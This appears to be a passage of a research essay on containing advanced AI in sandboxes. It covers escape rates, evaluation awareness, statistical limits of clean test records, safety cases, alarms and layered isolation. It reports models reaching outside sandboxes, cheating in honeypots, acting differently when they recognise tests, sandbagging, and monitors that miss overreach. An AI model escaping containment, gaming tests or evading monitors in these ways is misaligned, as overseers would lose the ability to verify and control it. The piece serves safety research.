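How often the models reached outside the sandbox depended heavily on their instructions. When Anthropic described the sandbox and listed six rules, including one to stop and say so if the task needed something the model did not have, the models reached outside 68–96% less often. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most six percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. So the models seem to have reached outside more because their instructions could be read as permission than because they were under pressure.

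A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox also helped. When Anthropic combined the rules, the reporting tool and an automatic check on each action, no model reached outside the sandbox in more than 3.7% of scenarios. Five of the six models never misused anything, and the sixth, Mythos 5, did so in 0.1% of scenarios.

These measures bring large improvements for very little work, and anyone running agents today should probably adopt them. But Anthropic says the rates do not predict how often models escape in real use, and that the measures are no substitute for fixing the sandbox. A rule restrains a system only if the system is inclined to follow it, and researchers studying a new opaque system do not yet know whether it is.

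### When a model recognises the test

The newer models may also have been careful because they suspected they were being tested. The commentator claudenews notes in *When an agent can escape* (2026) that Anthropic itself raises this possibility.

Current models can recognise tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the ability to recognise tests in two other companies' models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

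Evaluation awareness also affects what models do. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 with interpretability tools, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

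Suspicion of a test seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement on Siren. In the audits, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 differed by only one point in how often awareness of a test shaped their choices, yet on Siren, Mythos 5.1 misused what it found at least eight times as often. This is only a rough check, because the audits used different scenarios and the models may have found Siren easier or harder to recognise as a test.

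In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a test baited with an opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weak scoring system, though it had hardly cheated in most of the honeypots. It may have become better at spotting honeypots without becoming equally honest elsewhere.

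Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six of their models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A correct description and an incorrect one shifted the results in opposite directions.

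This fits peralice's result, since the added sentence revealed both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured. It also suggests that the rules in Siren may have worked partly by revealing the test's purpose, because a list of rules about the sandbox is a strong hint that someone wants to know whether the model will leave. That would matter less to keepers who planned to give their system the same rules in the study itself.

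### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system has been through N test runs without escaping. If each run has the same chance p of an escape and the runs are independent, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)^N. The highest p that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written partly for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by a statistician named Hanley. A surgeon who has lost none of 30 patients can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below about 10%.

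The table assumes that each run lasts an hour and that researchers do one at a time.

| Clean runs | Highest escape rate they leave open | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 weeks |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 340 years |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 340,000 years |

Many of the shorter SandboxEscapeBench runs cost about a dollar, so 3 million similar runs might be affordable, at about $3 million. Running them in parallel would save centuries. But OpenAI's agents exchanged messages across sandboxes meant to be separate. If parallel runs can help one another, they are not independent and the formula no longer applies.

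The escape rate that researchers can accept depends on the length of the study. To keep the chance of any escape in M runs to at most 1%, the rate per run must be below 0.01/M, and establishing that takes 300 × M test runs without an escape. A study of 1,000 runs would first need 300,000 such tests. If the tests use the system itself, they would expose researchers to it 300 times as much as the study would.

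Engineers ran into this problem with ordinary software decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that some safety-critical systems had to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour. In their original paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), they argued that such requirements are often beyond the state of the art, and that the difficulty is more often in showing that software meets them than in building it. A system may be that reliable, but confirming it by running the system would take 340,000 years.

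A related calculation gives the chance that a clean record will continue. If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then see t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%, but the chance of another ten is 99%. Clean tests can therefore support a study much shorter than the tests, if the study resembles them.

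Siren shows how little a test can prove even when it finds no misuse. With all the measures in place, five models misused nothing in more than 1,700 scenarios. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a misuse rate of up to 0.18%. That bound is probably too low, because the scenarios reuse the same 26 sandboxes. If a model's behaviour depended entirely on which sandbox it was in, the test would amount to about 26 independent trials, and the bound would be about 11%.

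The rule also assumes that researchers notice every failure. If they notice only one in ten, the bound is ten times as high. Anthropic's 141,006 reviewed runs included six break-ins that nobody had noticed at the time, a rate of one in 23,500. Had all the runs been counted as clean, the rule would have put the rate below one in 47,000. Anthropic now uses a classifier to monitor tests as they happen. If the classifier detects an aggressive attempt to escape or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

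### A system that can choose

All of this arithmetic treats an escape as an accident that happens at a fixed rate. That is reasonable for a worn-out part, which breaks as often outside a test as during one. But a system that can recognise a test may escape at a different rate when it is not being tested.

Suppose researchers start with a 90% belief that a system would never escape and a 10% suspicion that it would. They then run 1,000 tests and see no escapes. How much the suspicion should fall depends on what kind of escape they suspect:

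| If the suspicion is right, the system | Suspicion after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| Escapes in 1% of runs, whether or not they are tests | 0.0005% |
| Escapes only when it mistakes a test for real use, which happens once in 1,000 tests | 3.9% |
| Never escapes in a test | 10% |

The tests practically rule out a system that escapes at random. They are no evidence against a dangerous system that never escapes during a test, because it would produce the same record as a harmless one. More runs don't help with this, although more realistic runs might.

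Such a system would not need to be good at recognising tests. In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) discuss a system that behaves as though it is being tested unless it is sure that it is in real use, and only then acts on its real goals. They suggest making real use look more like a safety test, so that the system never becomes sure. Being studied in a research sandbox already looks much like being tested. This is mildly reassuring, because a system waiting for real use might behave well for the whole study.

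But a confined system that has found a way out it expects to work may not care whether it is in a test. When AISI tested three Anthropic models for sabotage of research, it found none. It cautioned, however, that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that AISI's method might not catch this. A sandboxed system with the same policy would not try to escape until it found a flaw it could rely on, however long that took, so researchers would have no clumsy attempts to learn from.

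A system can also hide dangerous abilities during testing and reveal them later, which Anthropic calls "sandbagging". Brazilek and Ornament point to recent results in which models did worse on tests that seemed to be about safety than on tests that seemed to measure ability. Sandbagging makes a test of whether a system can escape as hard to trust as a test of whether it will, because a system that fails on purpose looks the same as one that can't escape.

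Even a perfectly cooperative system might be more capable than everyone who tests the sandbox. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 never escaped the containers in the two hardest categories of SandboxEscapeBench. Someone who tested those containers with the best models available in late 2025 would have seen no escapes, although the researchers had deliberately put a hole in every one. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, got out of all of them at least once. More runs with the older models might have found some of these holes, but the rule of three would still have bounded the chance of escape only for those models, not for a better attacker such as a superintelligence.

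### Finding faults

Tests are much better at refuting a claim of security than at supporting one. A single escape shows that a sandbox isn't secure, whatever the system's motives. By the rule of three, if a fault lets a system out in 1% of runs, 300 independent runs have about a 95% chance of exposing it.

During the development of SandboxEscapeBench, for example, models found four ways out that the designers had not intended. Two used default login details left in the virtual machine, and another used a kernel flaw that was present for a different task. The designers were security specialists building a test of this kind of mistake, but they did not notice these routes until the models used them. They removed the shortcuts and then read through the successful escapes to look for others.

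Faults like these are worth finding even if the sandbox will eventually hold a far more capable AI, since a superintelligence could use an old password as easily as a current model can. Researchers should therefore readily reject a sandbox that fails a test, but they should have other kinds of evidence before accepting one that passes.

Researchers can also use a nested sandbox to check whether the monitoring detects a breakout and how long staff take to stop the run. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, but the people on call let the test continue. A drill might have exposed this weakness in the staff's response before a real escape did.

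## What evidence would justify starting the study?

Researchers would need a safety case to justify starting the study. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs must write one. A verified kernel and a month of clean tests are useful evidence, but someone still has to work out what they imply about a particular study and what they don't cover.

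AI companies already write something like this about models they use and sell. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment (models pursuing goals their makers did not intend) into eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Others concern how likely hidden misalignment is and how well safeguards would limit the harm. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Security arguments usually assume this without stating it, so writing it down helps readers dispute it.

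### An outline for one study

Suppose researchers want to run a neural network 1,000 times on inputs they chose, and record its internal activity on an offline computer. They might claim that the chance of the system affecting anything outside the room without permission, at any point in the study, is below one in 10,000.

The threat model might assume that the system wants to get out, remembers everything in its training data, and is no better at finding security flaws than the strongest model that has attacked this sandbox. That last assumption is an upper bound on the system's ability. The rest of the case could look like this:

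| Argument | Evidence | Stop the study if |
|---|---|---|
| The system is within the bound | Tests of its ability, and of earlier versions | It does something the bound rules out |
| A system within the bound can't get through the sandbox | Proofs where they exist, attacks by strong models, a check of the setup before each run | Anyone finds a new flaw in a part the sandbox relies on |
| If one layer fails, the others hold | Tests in which attackers start with control of one layer | Any layer fails, even harmlessly |
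| Staff would notice a breach and end the run in time | Planted breaches and timed drills | Staff can't explain an alarm within a fixed time |
| The results are safe to read and use | Limits on what leaves the room, and checks before anyone acts on it | Somebody asks to relax those limits |

Bounding the system's ability is difficult because the researchers can't fully test it without running the system. They would have to start with evidence from weaker versions and then expose themselves to the finished system gradually.

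The staff should also write down the stopping conditions before the study starts. By the time an alarm goes off, they may well have an innocent explanation for it and results they want to finish collecting.

### What the published guidance demands

Four documents discuss this kind of evidence in some detail. Only the 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues are about AI that may be smarter than the people containing it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes which containment measures worked and which failed in commercial products. OpenAI's plan of action and Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators both date from August 2026, after the break-ins.

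| Document | Main demands | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues' guidelines | Layers of different kinds, alarms, drills, and review by many independent experts | How much evidence is enough |
| Anthropic's containment account | Hard limits on what an agent can reach, so that safety doesn't rest on approving each action | How to study a model too dangerous to release |
| OpenAI's plan | Independent controls, automated attacks on them, and a time limit for explaining alarms | An upper bound on ability, and physical separation |
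| Anthropic's rules for evaluators | An offline sandbox, verified every time, with a supervised escape test and a live monitor | The security of the computer running the model, and proof that the monitor works |

None of them sets a limit on the size of the trusted base. Babcock and colleagues suggest judging each component by its complexity and its record in public databases of flaws. Anthropic's experience complicates this advice, because its established virtual machine and container software held up well, but a proxy it had written itself to filter network traffic failed. The proxy let agents contact Anthropic's own service, which they needed, and an attacker's hidden instructions made an agent use that service to upload a user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic concludes that the weakest layer is the one you built yourself. Keepers who replace a big old component with a small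 new one they wrote may therefore be worse off, unless they can verify it or get many people to attack it.

Monitoring software belongs in the trusted base too, so every alarm that keepers add is one more thing they have to protect. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that if an AI may be hostile, its transcripts are untrusted input and the systems that record and display them are critical to security. Anthropic ran into a minor version of this problem after a security exercise. Staff were discussing a working malicious prompt in the company's internal chat when somebody pointed out that some of the company's AI agents read the chat.

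Physical separation appears only in the 2017 guidelines, which suggest putting the data centre for a superintelligence somewhere very inaccessible. Anthropic's rules forbid internet access by default but leave the sandbox connected to the service that runs the model. OpenAI puts two separate layers of network control around high-risk work, though some of that work can still use a cached copy of the internet. These connections may be reasonable for companies that run tests constantly, but a study of recorded runs needs neither.

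But separation makes an AI harder to monitor. When Anthropic put an agent inside a virtual machine, customers complained that their security software couldn't monitor what happened inside. Anthropic lets them export logs afterwards, but admits that this isn't the same as watching live. The people running a disconnected computer would have to sit beside it or build a one-way link to send alarms out.

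Anthropic's rules on configuration are the strictest. Evaluators must verify the setup before every evaluation, which should have caught the machines that were online by mistake. They must also have the model examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. During this test, the model must be closely supervised, have no internet access, and be told to stop and report if it escapes. This is a good rule for current models, but a superintelligence may be too dangerous to use for checking its own sandbox.

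OpenAI warns that checking once isn't enough, because several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. It is therefore building automated tools to keep attacking its own controls. Researchers running a single short study can take the easier option of changing nothing until it ends.

### Alarms, shutdowns and outsiders

Babcock and colleagues divide alarms into semantic tripwires, which respond to what an AI is thinking or planning, and technical ones, which respond to events such as code running where it shouldn't. They want the alarms outside the layers the AI can inspect. An alarm that triggers a shutdown also prevents the AI from keeping its partial progress after a failed attempt and continuing the next day.

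But alarms can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, mentions a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological misuse. Even working alarms miss things. For example, the automatic reviewer in Anthropic's coding product misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude oversteps its task.

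People then have to respond, and they get tired. Users of the same product approved about 93% of its requests for permission. Some of Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. The 2017 guidelines warned that developers might ignore or disable tripwires for this reason, "to disastrous effect".

The obvious way to test the safeguards is to plant breaches without telling the people on duty when to expect them. The guidelines call for supervision tested by varied drills, and OpenAI is adding decoys and automated probes. Anthropic asks evaluators for a monitor that can end a run, but not for evidence that it detects breaches. Even catching every planted breach would show only that the safeguards work against the kinds of breach somebody thought to plant.

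A shutdown is useful only if the remaining layers hold until it happens. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. The other layers might therefore have to hold for an hour, and in practice a shutdown can take longer. Rein links to an OpenAI report about an agent that reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, a person was looking at it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

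When OpenAI published its plan, it was still building the tools to halt evaluations across the company and to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert. For a superintelligence, it would be safer if every run stopped unless somebody kept approving it. But given the 93% figure, staff would probably soon approve out of habit.

Outside review matters because "anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break", a saying quoted by Babcock and colleagues. They think good security takes time and scrutiny from many independent experts. None of the four documents requires an outsider's approval before a study starts. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, but the investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs.

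Outside reviewers sometimes reject an argument. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Reviewers' access varies a lot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was based only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping other AI developers.

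*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of verifying safety cases is premature. Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, says that companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore thinks outsiders should produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. This is a fair criticism of the outline above, since a table like that is easy to fill with evidence that nobody knows how to weigh. But writing the claims down at least shows which measurements are missing.

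### Three layers and one shared flaw

Suppose a sandbox has three layers, and each fails in one study out of 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same study is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose there is also a shared flaw, such as one administrator's password that opens every layer, and that it defeats all three in one study out of 1,000. The chance of an escape becomes

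0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in 1,000. The shared flaw is ten times rarer than the failure of any single layer, yet it makes the sandbox about 1,000 times worse. Most of the obvious improvements then achieve almost nothing:

| Change | Chance of escape if layers are independent | Chance with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Add a fourth layer | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
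| Make every layer ten times more reliable | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Make the shared flaw ten times rarer | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 10,000 |

Testing the layers separately would hardly reveal the shared flaw, because it would raise each layer's apparent failure rate only from 1% to 1.1%. Keepers would need about 3,000 tests of the whole sandbox to have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw even once. A capable system makes the problem worse because it would look for the flaw rather than run into it by chance.

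Real isolation layers often share points of failure. Anthropic describes six main isolation mechanisms around one of its products, but four of them depend on the kernel inside the virtual machine, so an agent that took control of that kernel would face only the other two. Anthropic knew this and designed those outer two to provide most of the protection, but multiplying six failure rates together would still give a far too low estimate of the chance that all six fail. The four break-ins by Claude models also had a common source, since all happened in tests built by the same partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

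The layers may also share a flaw because one person can switch them all off, or because one AI auditor checked every layer and missed the same kind of mistake in each. Babcock and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of technique, such as emulation and physical isolation, rather than several of one kind. This helps with technical flaws. To look for the other kinds, keepers could assume, as OpenAI does, that any single service or computer may already be compromised. They could then give a test team full control of each part in turn, including one administrator's account, and check which other protections fail.

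### How much rests on the bound

All these failure rates assume a system of some particular ability. Suppose each of three independent layers fails one time in 100 against a system within the bound, but half the time against a system beyond it. If the keepers are 95% sure that the system is within the bound, the chance of an escape is

0.95 × 0.01³ + 0.05 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.00625,

or about one in 160. Nearly all of that comes from the 5% chance that they have underestimated the system. Making the layers a hundred times better against weaker systems would change almost nothing, while becoming 99% sure of the bound would cut the risk to about one in 800.

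Safety arguments about today's models also rely on the models' limited abilities. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to what the models couldn't do, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

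Limits on ability are also getting harder to demonstrate. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Claude Mythos 5, hoping to quickly set an upper bound on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR couldn't set a bound. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it had misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended work.

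In November the same organisation published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which makes much the same point about models in general and adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These are mostly measures of research ability, and a bound on the ability to find security flaws might be easier or harder to establish. The public tests of container escape are also saturated.

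When the bound no longer holds, the conclusion needs other support. Evidence that the system has no goal of doing harm could provide it, but for an opaque system, that is one of the things the study was meant to establish. Safeguards could also provide support, but Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from models with severe misalignment that is hidden and present in every context. This assessment seems honest, but it is not enough to justify starting to study a superintelligence.

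The most promising replacement is probably a limit on the system's opportunities. Researchers can fix the number and length of runs, the inputs, and the amount of information that gets out, and they can check all of these without knowing how clever the system is. They would still have to trust the hardware and handle the results carefully, but they would no longer need to predict how well the system could use tools and feedback it doesn't have.

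### Is any of this enough?

People who have thought about containment give three quite different answers. They disagree more about whether anyone will know how capable the next system is than about sandboxes.

Layered evidence may be enough if capability rises in small steps. Babcock and colleagues describe a gradual path to advanced AI in which people have time to learn about each system by experiment. Each new system would then be only a little more capable than the one that audited its sandbox, and keepers could leave a safety margin for the difference. Much of current practice relies on a similar assumption. Anthropic's case against hidden misalignment rests partly on experience with its earlier models, and METR was somewhat reassured by evidence that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend.

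Small errors can accumulate on this path. If each step carries a 2% chance of an unnoticed mistake, 20 steps carry a 33% chance of at least one. The steps may not stay small, and Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that in Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go programs had been improving against amateurs for years, so the jump depends somewhat on where you measure it. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent more incidents as agents improve.

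Someone who relies on small steps should change their mind if a new system far exceeds forecasts, or if evaluators can no longer tell how large the last step was. They should also change their mind if a model escapes through a sandbox layer that the previous model attacked thoroughly and failed to break.

A stricter answer is that the study should start only if there is strong theoretical reason to think nobody can get around the sandbox. Babcock and colleagues call this heavy containment. They say earlier work on containment generally assumed a superintelligence, which could use any exploit that seemed theoretically possible, so no weaker sandbox would be acceptable. Their other two levels are light containment, such as virtual machines and firewalls, and medium containment, which adds measures such as live supervision and specialised hardware at modest cost. On that scale, nearly everything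 OpenAI and Anthropic adopted in August 2026 is light or medium.

This standard's great advantage is that it doesn't require a bound on the AI's ability. But existing proofs don't cover the hardware or the people, and a "strong theoretical reason" can be much weaker than a proof. The guidelines' own examples of heavy containment range from encrypted computation, which relies on mathematics, to a remote data centre, which is only hard to reach. Babcock and colleagues also doubt that researchers in a race would accept such handicaps, since anyone who did would fall behind.

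Supporters of this view might accept less than proof if there were a reliable way to measure the limits of an AI's ability to find flaws. The guidelines call for research on such limits. Supporters might instead decide that even proof is inadequate if a system escaped a properly verified sandbox through a physical effect that the proof had not modelled.

The remaining answer is that no available evidence is enough, so nobody should build or run such a system. Bensinger and co-authors, including Yudkowsky and Soares, expect human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". They argue that it would very likely pursue its own goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that people would not survive the result. They want governments to step in before anyone builds it. If they are right, a safety case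 for the sandbox comes too late, because the system already exists by then.

Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He doubts that people can control a superintelligence indefinitely at all, whereas Bensinger and colleagues tie their prediction to present methods. But he also co-wrote the 2017 guidelines, which treat containment as a useful tool for testing, so his pessimism about permanent control doesn't rule out every brief experiment.

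This difference affects what evidence could persuade them. Bensinger and colleagues would presumably want a far better understanding of how training produces goals, good enough to predict what a system will do before it becomes too powerful to correct. Yampolskiy would need a reason to think that some method of control keeps working however capable the system becomes. Years of good behaviour probably wouldn't persuade any of them, since an AI with bad goals might, in the words of the guidelines, avoid attention "until it is confident that it's beyond their control".

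This position is hard to argue with if the plan is to run a superintelligence as an agent. It is less convincing about a few short recorded runs on a disconnected computer, where the system would have very little to work with. And if somebody else has already built the system, refusing to study it would leave people to decide what to do about it while knowing almost nothing about how it works. Defenders of the position can reply that anyone who spends billions on a superintelligence will want to use it for more than brief, isolated runs.
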